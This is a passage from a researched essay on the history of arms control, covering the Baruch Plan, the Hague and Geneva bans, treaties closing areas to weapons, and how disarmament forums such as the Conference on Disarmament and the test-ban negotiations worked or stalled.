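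| 3 | International safeguards become fully effective | Committees work out how to share science and check compliance |
| 4 | The United States disposes of its bombs, with no date fixed in advance | States set up a control system, if they can agree on one |

The United States risked little at the survey stage. Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's best uranium, and talks might have exposed that, but the United States would have kept its bombs and factories. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal where its uranium was and probably how far its research had got. American planners were short of targets, and that information could have helped them plan an attack.

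Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped after the survey and lost almost nothing.

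The risk to the United States would grow as it transferred plants and knowledge to the Authority. Each transfer would teach the Authority's staff, some of them Soviet, more about how to make a bomb. It might also reveal how few bombs the United States had. In January 1946 it had about seven, although one group of its own military planners, who were not told the number because of secrecy, assumed 196. The consultants answered that theory was worth much less than experience of running the plants, and that if the system broke down during the transition, all the working plants would be in the United States.

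The Soviet Union would have had to give foreign officials free access to its territory, and those officials would have worked for an organisation in which it expected to be outvoted. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that the Authority would in practice be American. Meanwhile, the United States could have gone on making bombs, because the plan did not say when production had to stop. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, attacked the plan for this reason.

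The United States had demobilised most of its army and was relying on the atomic bomb to offset the much larger Soviet forces in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on Acheson's committee, warned that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. The danger for the Soviet Union was that it would open its territory first, relying only on an American promise, and the United States would then never dispose of its bombs.

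The Soviet plan put disarmament before controls. This shifted almost all the early risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Soviet officials acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

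The sides also disagreed about what disarming meant. Dismantling a bomb leaves its uranium or plutonium, which is the hard part to make. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed destroying the weapons but made no provision for this material. The American delegate replied that controlling the material was the real issue. The commission could not agree on a definition of "destruction".

Neither government could have fully taken back its main concession. The Soviet Union could not have hidden its mines and laboratories again after revealing them. The United States could have built new bombs, but it could not have erased what Soviet scientists had learned. A fair schedule would have had to match these losses step by step, and the two governments had no common way to value them.

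Some American officials had tried to make the sequence more flexible. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Lilienthal's consultants preferred not to write about stages at all, because they thought a timetable would imply distrust and make the plan look American. They gave in when Acheson's committee insisted. Groves wanted every step spelled out, so Americans would know where they stood if somebody "doublecrossed them". Bush also wanted clear stages, though perhaps to reassure other countries that the United States meant to give up its monopoly. The commission never produced the detailed schedule that either purpose required.

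### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

In July 1946 Gromyko told the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said the kind of inspection Baruch wanted was incompatible with national sovereignty. The delegates turned to a committee of scientists, who reported in the autumn that they had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The scientists had deliberately left political feasibility aside, so their report did not help settle the dispute.

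At the end of December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet delegation abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*. The report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto it. Baruch and his staff then resigned.

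The commission continued for nearly three more years. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants but refused to let inspectors live in the country. The majority complained that the proposal barely addressed hidden plants. The Soviet Union also suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". That could have moved the argument away from the Security Council's veto, and Wu describes it as a possible missed opportunity to bargain.

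By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer himself was urging the United States to leave the talks. The commission admitted in its third report, in May 1948, that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed approval of all three reports in the Security Council that summer. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not impose it on anyone.

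Some Americans favored force, including the military analyst George Eliot, who in a 1949 book urged Washington to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, ending the American monopoly that Baruch had offered to trade. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November.

### Why the plans failed

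The American terms are the easiest explanation to document. Wu found that officials in Washington concentrated on designing a system that would work and gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. Baruch's team believed it had offered as much as the United States could safely give. If the talks failed, the country would still have the bomb, and many officials expected it to stay ahead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating for propaganda. A better offer might have shown whether a bargain was possible, though it may not have been.

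Stalin's bomb programme is a strong reason to doubt that he would have accepted international control. He ordered a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Although this is a loyal diplomat's recollection, it fits the timing, and historians broadly share his view.

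The Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, mostly from the last three months of 1946, show how the government handled the talks. In October Skobel'tsyn complained to his superiors that Soviet diplomats were on a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose any verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were making the same criticism. He asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later.

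The Soviet leaders followed the negotiations closely and were willing to adjust their public position on inspection. The change was limited, because the proposed bodies would have sat within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The historian David Holloway, who introduces the documents, warns that this attention does not show that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and a respectable counterproposal helped them do so. The cables were written too late to show how Stalin might have responded to a more generous offer in 1945.

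Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union grew throughout the period. In early 1946 Canada uncovered a Soviet spy ring that had been collecting atomic information, and the two powers quarrelled over Iran and Eastern Europe. Wu mentions the argument that the Soviet Union might have accepted some inspectors if the United States had recognised its control of Eastern Europe. This is speculative, and such a deal would have sacrificed the independence of other countries in exchange for atomic control.

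Secrecy made all of this worse. In 1945 Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, while Groves usually said twenty. Groves was relying partly on his secret effort to corner the uranium market, so few people could challenge him, and Truman believed him. Bush and Conant were right. Had Truman accepted their estimate, the American monopoly would have looked like something to trade away quickly. Soviet secrecy hid how badly the war had weakened the country, and fear of exposing weakness still made Khrushchev wary of inspectors in the test ban talks.

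I think Stalin's programme is the strongest of these explanations, because it would probably have defeated a fairer American plan too. The American terms still mattered, because they meant nobody tested how firm his refusal was. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They suggest that success would have required very different circumstances, such as parity between the two powers in both atomic and conventional forces, or leaders who feared an arms race far more.

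Lilienthal came to think the whole approach had been wrong. In lectures at Princeton in 1963, he said the bomb's enormous power had led him and his colleagues to look for an equally sweeping "Grand Solution". They had treated the atom as a single problem separate from the rest of foreign policy, and he no longer believed it had a single answer.

### The weaker agency of 1957

The next American proposal was much more modest and let governments keep their weapons programmes. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower suggested that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses.

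Soviet leaders were sceptical but eventually joined the negotiations. They hoped to gain political influence and scientific contacts, and they did not want the United States to dominate civilian atomic energy worldwide. Twelve countries drafted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Washington in early 1956, and the agency began work in 1957.

The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and applies safeguards to check that states do not divert materials to weapons. It does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors, and its statute did not require any country to disarm. India and other developing countries, with Soviet support, objected even to the proposed safeguards. The agency can report serious breaches to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

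Governments had thus accepted much of what Lilienthal's consultants had rejected in 1946. Countries would run their own atomic industries and promise to use them peacefully, and inspectors would check that they did. Governments could accept this partly because no state with nuclear weapons had to give any up. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

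## Choosing what to limit

Governments that refused to hand a technology over to an international body could still agree to limit it, but they had to decide what to forbid. A rule can forbid a way of using a weapon, a kind of harm or a class of device. It can also keep weapons out of a place or cap their number, as negotiators did with battleships in 1922. Each kind of rule leaves different things lawful and requires different evidence of a breach.

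### Use: gas and germs

The Hague conference of 1899 produced three declarations on new weapons. In *Declaration (IV,1)*, states gave up dropping explosives from balloons, "or by other new methods of a similar nature", for five years. In *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, they gave up using projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas. The third, reprinted in Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, banned the use of bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body".

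A state could still make and store all of these weapons. The balloon and gas declarations applied only in wars between parties, and they lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the war.

The delegates first meant the balloon ban to be permanent. Captain William Crozier, an American officer, reopened the question. He argued that aircraft might one day strike accurately enough to shorten battles, and the conference settled on five years. The ban expired in September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty register. Its replacement, the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907), was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. By 1907 aircraft looked useful, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane near Tripoli.

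The gas declaration banned only gas delivered by projectile, the method its drafters had imagined. In 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that this was technically lawful because no projectile carried the gas.

The *Geneva Protocol* (1925) closed that gap by banning the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivers them. It also bans "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it does not restrict making or storing any of these weapons.

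The delegates had first considered a different kind of limit. In May 1925, at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, the American senator Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting war gases. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts that the conference consulted scientists, who replied that peacetime industry used all the necessary materials every day. One French professor saw "very little difference" between manufacturing medicines and manufacturing poisons for war. An export ban would also have put countries without a chemical industry at the mercy of those that had one. The delegates concluded that they could ban the use of gas but not the trade in it.

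The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that this makes the protocol a contract. If one party uses gas, its victim may respond with gas, and no party has obligations under it to colonies, rebel groups or states that haven't joined.

Many governments made this explicit in reservations when they joined. They would be bound only towards other parties, and would no longer be bound towards an enemy if its forces or its allies' forces broke the rules. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all made such declarations, according to FAS's *Geneva Protocol*. This made the protocol what NTI calls "a no-first-use agreement". A state could lawfully keep a stockpile for retaliation, and the threat of retaliation gave its enemies a reason to comply. Most parties have since withdrawn their reservations, which clashed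 with the later treaties banning possession of chemical and biological weapons. The protocol had 146 parties in April 2025.

### Use: bombers and submarines

Governments tried to allow some uses of aircraft and submarines and forbid others. Delegates at the Washington conference of 1921–22 thought a ban on military aircraft impossible, so a commission of jurists from six countries met at The Hague to draft rules for their use. Article 24 of the Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War and Air Warfare* (1923) allows bombing only against a military objective, one whose destruction would bring "an obvious military advantage". It lists troops, depots, important arms factories and transport lines that serve military purposes as such objectives.

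The Dutch and Japanese delegations wanted to forbid all bombing of towns away from the fighting on land. The Americans wanted commanders to weigh a target's importance against the danger to civilians. The draft was stricter far from the front, where a crew that could not hit its target without indiscriminate bombing was not allowed to attack it. Near the front, a commander could bomb a town if the troops concentrated there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

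No government adopted the rules. All the major powers criticised them as unrealistic, according to the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law*. Papers cited in Hanke's *The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare* (1993) show that British views were less settled. In 1932 the Air Ministry favoured adopting the rules, but in 1938 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned British defence policy, saw "grave dangers" in restrictions that an enemy could easily violate. The rules still influenced British bombing instructions of the period, which called it "clearly illegal" to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target somewhere inside it.

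Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. Lamberth and Scharre trace the end of this restraint to August 1940, when German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. A crew flying at night could break a rule against bombing cities without meaning to.

Submarines could not safely follow the older law of the sea, which required a warship to stop a merchant ship and get the people on board to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main protection, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could then sink it. A treaty signed at Washington in 1922 would have held submarines to the old rules and also banned gas. France objected to the submarine provisions and refused to ratify, so the gas ban never took effect either.

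The naval powers tried again in Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if nearby land or another ship made them safe in the sea and weather conditions at the time. Most of the treaty expired in 1936, but the powers repeated the submarine rules that November in a protocol with no end date. Any state could join the protocol, and Germany did so within weeks.

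A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Submarines would have lost most of their value against merchant shipping if they had obeyed the rules, and neither Germany nor the United States accepted that loss for long.

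Lamberth and Scharre conclude that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. A complete ban is simpler, and both sides can easily see when someone has broken it. The type of rule may not fully explain the difference, however, because bombers and submarines also offered more hope of winning a war than gas did.

### Place: Antarctica, space and the seabed

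During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries closed three areas to some or all weapons.

| Treaty | Area | Forbidden | Still lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Everything south of 60° south | All military measures, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests; nuclear explosions | Soldiers and military equipment in support of science |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Orbit, the Moon and other celestial bodies | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space; bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on celestial bodies | Military satellites, conventional weapons in orbit, missiles that pass through space |
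| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | The seabed more than 12 nautical miles from shore | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction placed there, with their launchers and stores | Submarines carrying nuclear missiles in the water above |

Limiting where an activity is allowed can make compliance easier to check. Military bases are banned in Antarctica, so finding one is enough to show a violation, and no one has to count weapons or work out how their owner plans to use them. States active in Antarctica may also send observers to any station at any time.

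Space was harder to check, because a satellite might carry a hidden bomb. The Outer Space Treaty provides for visits to installations on the Moon but not for inspection of satellites before launch. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) found that American officials were content to rely on their own intelligence. A 1966 American report judged that a programme to put bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult to conceal".

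These treaties kept weapons out of places where armed forces had little need to put them, since missiles in silos and submarines could already reach their targets. The number of nuclear weapons continued to grow.

### Effect: weather modification

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft flew about 2,600 missions to seed clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route from North Vietnam through Laos. They used silver iodide to prolong the rainy season and turn the roads to mud. The journalist Jack Anderson reported the operation in 1971. In 1974 the Defense Department described it to a Senate subcommittee and conceded that it could not verify the results.

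The Senate had called for a treaty in 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1975, and the Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in 1977. Parties agree not to use environmental modification as a weapon against one another if it has "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The ban covers any deliberate manipulation of natural processes, so it applies to artificial earthquakes and tidal waves as well as rainmaking.

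Negotiators recorded what each word meant:

- "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

An attack qualifies if it meets any one of these tests. Rainmaking that muddied fifty square kilometres for a week would probably meet none of them. Mexico objected that the threshold in effect permitted smaller attacks. The operation over Laos covered enough area to count as widespread, but the treaty also requires "destruction, damage or injury", and it is debatable whether muddy roads count.

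A rule about effects also requires the victim to prove that the harm happened and that another state caused it, which is hard because droughts and floods can happen naturally. If the United States could not measure the results of its own rainmaking, North Vietnam would have had even more trouble doing so.

### Device: blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. That wording avoids a weakness of the 1899 gas declaration, which covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, and so arguably did not cover a shell that also scattered shrapnel. The protocol also bars parties from transferring blinding lasers to anyone, but not from making them.

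Armies kept the lasers they already relied on to measure distances and guide bombs. They may also use lasers against an enemy's optical equipment. Incidental blinding by these lasers does not break the ban, though parties must take feasible precautions to prevent it.

Lamberth and Scharre observe that the negotiators banned an intended use of lasers and set no limit on their power, so they did not have to predict how the technology would develop. The drawback is that an inspector can more easily measure a beam's strength than find out what its designer intended it for.

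### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe's general theory uses two properties to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. Nearly every weapon has a related civilian technology, so they argue that calling a technology dual use explains little.

**Distinguishability** is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is high when military and civilian versions look different, follow different paths of development, operate in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. For example, a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship. When distinguishability is low, states need much more information to detect cheating.

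**Integration** is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and economy. It tends to be high when a technology is cheap and has many uses. High integration makes inspection more dangerous for the inspected state. Inspectors checking a factory for armed drones, for example, might also learn about the country's other drones, its capacity to build more in wartime and its commercial secrets.

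The two properties give four combinations. The table shows how many of the 29 historical episodes in the study produced some agreement.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | *Best prospects.* Space before 1970, long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes | *Modest prospects; states need intrusive inspection.* Nuclear, chemical, early biological technology, early rockets, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles. Agreements in 3 of 6 |
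| **High integration** | *Modest prospects; states restrict inspection or do without it.* Warships, aircraft, artillery, lasers and others. Agreements in 16 of 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries | *A "dead zone".* Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space after 1970, biological technology after 1953. Agreements in 1 of 5 |

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. They hold other influences, such as the balance of power, constant and ask what difference these two properties make, but they do not claim that technology determines everything.

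Their best evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and for missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

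Civilian and military uses of space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Early satellites each did one job, and intelligence agencies could usually tell what it was. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both economies and armed forces depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. In a 1984 report, the White House argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could reveal too much.

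Worsening relations between the two countries might also explain the failure. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks were already stuck in June 1979, when the same governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles. This is a good answer for the 1970s but a weaker one for the 1980s, when the Reagan administration had its own plans for missile defence in space.

The table also suggests that distinguishability matters more than integration. All 18 episodes with easily distinguished technology produced an agreement, whatever the level of integration, compared with 4 of the 11 others. Integration seems mainly to affect how states check compliance. These counts are generous, however, because any agreement counts as a success, even one that states later broke. The submarine rules, for example, belong to a category that the study rates as strong support.

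One of the study's placements looks doubtful. It scores both chemical technology and modern biological technology as hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration, yet it puts chemistry among the cases with modest prospects and biology in the dead zone. The placements match the outcomes, since the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not, but identical scores cannot explain that difference.

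Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, and for technologies there they suggest limiting behaviour rather than possession. Other states can often observe what a weapon does even if they cannot inspect how it works, but they learn of a violation only after the damage is done. The delegates of 1925 accepted the same trade-off when they found that they could not separate war gases from ordinary chemicals.

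### Are early bans only for weapons nobody wants?

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds most often with weapons "that are not especially valuable". Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have found them uniquely useful and kept them. Most early bans fit this pattern. Governments gave up military bases in Antarctica, warheads on the seabed and large-scale weather warfare when they had little use for them. The balloon ban lost support as aircraft improved.

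Orbital weapons and blinding lasers fit the pattern less well, because some militaries were interested in the banned weapons or in something close to them. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that flew part of an orbit, which American officials judged lawful because it did not complete the orbit. In 1995 a Chinese company offered for sale a laser designed to injure eyes, and that autumn the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that critics said could blind. Militaries could accept the bans partly because the wording still allowed what they valued more.

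The claim is also hard to test. It becomes circular if the only evidence that states did not much want a weapon is that they agreed to give it up. Lamberth and Scharre also accept a partly separate explanation based on timing, which is that a ban may be easier before armed forces come to rely on a weapon for their defence.

Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* argues that negotiating humanitarian limits on a weapon can itself lower the weapon's value. Armies once considered landmines and cluster bombs indispensable, but many governments now reject them. The bans on these weapons came after armies had used them for decades, so they challenge the broader claim that states give up only what they never wanted.

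The five countries that recently left the mine ban show the limits of this reply. They left because the threat from Russia made mines valuable to them again. Most other parties, which face no comparable threat of invasion, have kept the ban.

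## Where the rules were negotiated and who could block them

The number of governments that had to agree, and which of them wrote the first draft, often mattered as much as what they proposed to limit. The League of Nations made the most ambitious attempt when it brought nearly every state and nearly every kind of weapon into one negotiation.

### One treaty for everyone, 1932–34

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. About sixty states took part, including the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which then belonged to the League. They wanted a single treaty on armies, navies and air forces that would bring about the general arms reduction the Allies had led Germany to expect in 1919.

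The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and barred it from having tanks or military aircraft. Germany now demanded equality of rights, which meant that the others had to disarm to its level or let it rearm to theirs. France had a smaller population and less industry than Germany, and relied on its lead in weapons for protection. It would not give up that lead without a firm promise of help against a German attack, which is why its plan for aircraft included a League force. Britain and the United States would not make such a promise, so no limit on tanks or troops could give Germany equality without removing the protection France relied on.

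The delegates tried to get around the problem by banning only weapons that were mainly useful for attack. They asked technical committees to identify these, but the experts tended to defend whatever their own forces relied on. Britain and the United States, which had large battle fleets, called submarines offensive, while smaller naval powers called submarines defensive and battleships offensive. In June 1932 President Hoover proposed abolishing tanks, bombers and large mobile guns and cutting much of the rest by about a third. In July the conference passed a resolution of general principles that included only parts of his proposal, by 41 votes to 2 with 8 abstentions. Germany and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Germany then stopped attending.

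A majority could vote through a resolution, but it could not make Germany accept military inferiority or France accept equality. A disarmament treaty without either country would have been worthless to the other.

Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States met privately in December and declared that Germany should have equality of rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". Germany could cite the promise of equality, and France the condition about security. Germany returned to the conference, but Hitler became chancellor a few weeks later. On 14 October 1933 Britain presented a revised plan under which Germany would go through a supervised trial period of about four years before the other powers reduced their weapons. Germany left the conference the same day and announced that it would leave the League. The remaining delegates met on and off until late 1934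 without reaching any agreement.

Hitler wanted to rearm and would probably have wrecked any agreement. But the conference had already met for a year before he took power, and had agreed only on general principles. In 1922, five naval powers had agreed on limits for battleships in about three months. Fewer countries had to agree, and they didn't have to settle Germany's future first.

### Two chairmen and one draft

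During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting themselves. In 1960 they joined Britain and France in setting up a disarmament committee of ten countries, five from NATO and five from the Warsaw Pact. It met from March to June and achieved very little, according to Cartagena's *Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament* (2019). Washington and Moscow then agreed on a larger committee, which began work in Geneva in March 1962. It added eight countries that belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

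The chair of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's meetings rotated daily among its members in alphabetical order, but the American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairmen and managed its business. For four treaties, starting in 1967, they worked out a text in private, then presented it to the committee either jointly or as two identical drafts. The other members proposed changes, and the co-chairmen decided which to accept.

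| Treaty | Joint or matching drafts | Opened for signature | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1967 | July 1968 | 10 months |
| Seabed Treaty | October 1969 | February 1971 | 16 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1971 | April 1972 | 8 months |
| Environmental Modification Convention | August 1975 | May 1977 | 21 months |

These intervals leave out the private bargaining, so they make the method look faster than it was. The two powers proposed rival drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965 and took two years to reconcile them. The method saved time afterwards, because their allies rarely held out once the two powers agreed, and the non-aligned countries had one complete text to amend instead of two plans to choose between.

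The records of the Seabed Treaty show the order in which governments saw a text. In October 1969 the Soviet delegate presented a draft "agreed between the Soviet Union and the United States" to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, as the enlarged committee was now called. According to FAS, the Soviet and American co-chairmen revised it three times after suggestions in the committee and at the United Nations. Some countries claimed territorial waters up to 200 miles wide, so delegates had to agree how far from shore the treaty's seabed began, and they chose 12 miles. On 13 April 1970 the Soviet co-chairman gave his American counterpart a new version. The State Department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970) instructed American diplomats to get NATO's agreement by 22 April so that the co-chairmen could formally present the text to the whole committee the next day.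 The allies had about a week to object.

Other countries could still win substantial changes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew from eight articles to eleven between August 1967 and January 1968, and one delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee that the new text was longer "to good effect". Mexico pressed for a duty to share civilian nuclear technology, and the final treaty contains a version of it. Mexico also opposed the high threshold in the ban on environmental warfare, but the threshold stayed. Mexico may have had more influence over the Non-Proliferation Treaty because that treaty was useless to the two powers unless countries without nuclear weapons signed it, whereas the ban on environmental warfare mainly concerned the few countries that might attempt it.

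Cartagena, a Spanish diplomat, follows the researcher John Borrie in calling the Geneva committee falsely multilateral. In this view, the United States and the Soviet Union used it to make their own bargains look universal. The most serious gap in its membership was that two of the five nuclear powers had no part in writing the rules, because France refused to take its seat and China was not a member.

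By the 1970s many governments were unhappy with slow progress and with the absence of France and China, according to *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by GAO, the US congressional auditors. All 149 UN members sent delegations to the special session in New York in May and June 1978. They endorsed a new Geneva committee of 40 countries, including all five nuclear powers, and a rotating chair replaced the co-chairmen. France took its seat in 1979 and China in 1980. The committee has been called the Conference on Disarmament since 1984.

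### When every member has a veto

The new body kept the **consensus rule**, under which any one participating state can block a decision. GAO explains that in a cooperative meeting, delegations that dislike part of a text state their reservations for the record and let it pass. The result carries more weight than a narrow majority vote, though the text may be weaker. But a delegation can also refuse to let the text pass, and in the Conference on Disarmament it need not give a reason, according to the Acronym Institute's *Conference on Disarmament*.

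The rule covers procedure as well as treaties. Each January the members must agree on an agenda and a programme of work, and negotiating groups from the previous year lapse unless every member agrees to renew them. In 1998 the conference set up a group to negotiate a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for bombs. The group worked for three weeks before the annual session ended, and members could not agree to revive it the next year. Governments also began to make talks on one subject conditional on talks on another. The United States wanted talks on bomb material but refused talks on weapons in space, and Russia and China would not accept talks on bomb material alone.

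The Geneva talks had always worked by consensus, so that rule alone cannot explain why the conference stopped producing treaties after 1996. Cartagena argues that the Cold War alliances had kept their members in line, so two or three governments could settle a matter and the rest would follow. Once the Soviet bloc broke up, each member began to use the veto in its own interest.

Discipline within the Cold War alliances helped the Conference on Disarmament reach agreement only when the alliances' leaders wanted one. The conference concluded no treaty between 1979 and 1991, when the alliances were still intact, and it finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

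Members could see the danger of obstruction. In 1996 the conference admitted 23 more states, including Iraq, which was then under UN sanctions. The newcomers promised in a joint letter not to use the rules of procedure to obstruct the conference's work, as the United States had insisted with British and Russian support. The promise expired after two years for those not under sanctions. The existing members made no such promise, and that summer one of them blocked the most important treaty under negotiation.

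### The test ban goes to New York

In 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously asked the conference to negotiate a ban on all nuclear test explosions, and talks began in January 1994. By the summer of 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, had a final draft. India rejected it, and an Indian delegate said the country would never sign "this unequal treaty". India had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954, but it now objected that the treaty contained no commitment to nuclear disarmament. It also said that countries with advanced laboratories could keep improving their weapons through computer simulation and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

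India also opposed the condition for entry into force. The treaty takes effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the conference's work. The list included India, Pakistan and Israel. Some nuclear powers did not want to be bound while those three remained free to test. India saw the list as an attempt to force it into a treaty it had rejected.

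The negotiations ended in August without consensus, so the conference could not send the text to the General Assembly. Instead, Belgium circulated the draft in Geneva as a national document, and Australia submitted it to the Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, and five countries abstained. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

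This manoeuvre defeated India's veto over the text but left the 44-state condition in place. Each of the 44 could now stop the treaty from taking effect just by doing nothing. Nine of them still do:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

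In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the treaty's preparatory organisation, the CTBTO. Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to doing so.

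Even so, the test ban has had some effect. No state has announced a nuclear test explosion after signing the treaty. India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested between 2006 and 2017, have not signed. Signing already obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and the preparatory organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network. But no party can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. The nuclear powers may also have refrained from testing as much because they did not need more tests as because of the treaty, and their restraint is under strain. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened late in 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny.

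Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly does not always end this way. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, and its supporters also took it to the Assembly. The treaty needed ratification by any fifty states, and it took effect at the end of 2014. But according to Project Ploughshares, negotiators had wanted the large arms exporters to join, and critics blame this for the treaty's loopholes and lack of an enforcement body.

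### The mine ban leaves the consensus talks

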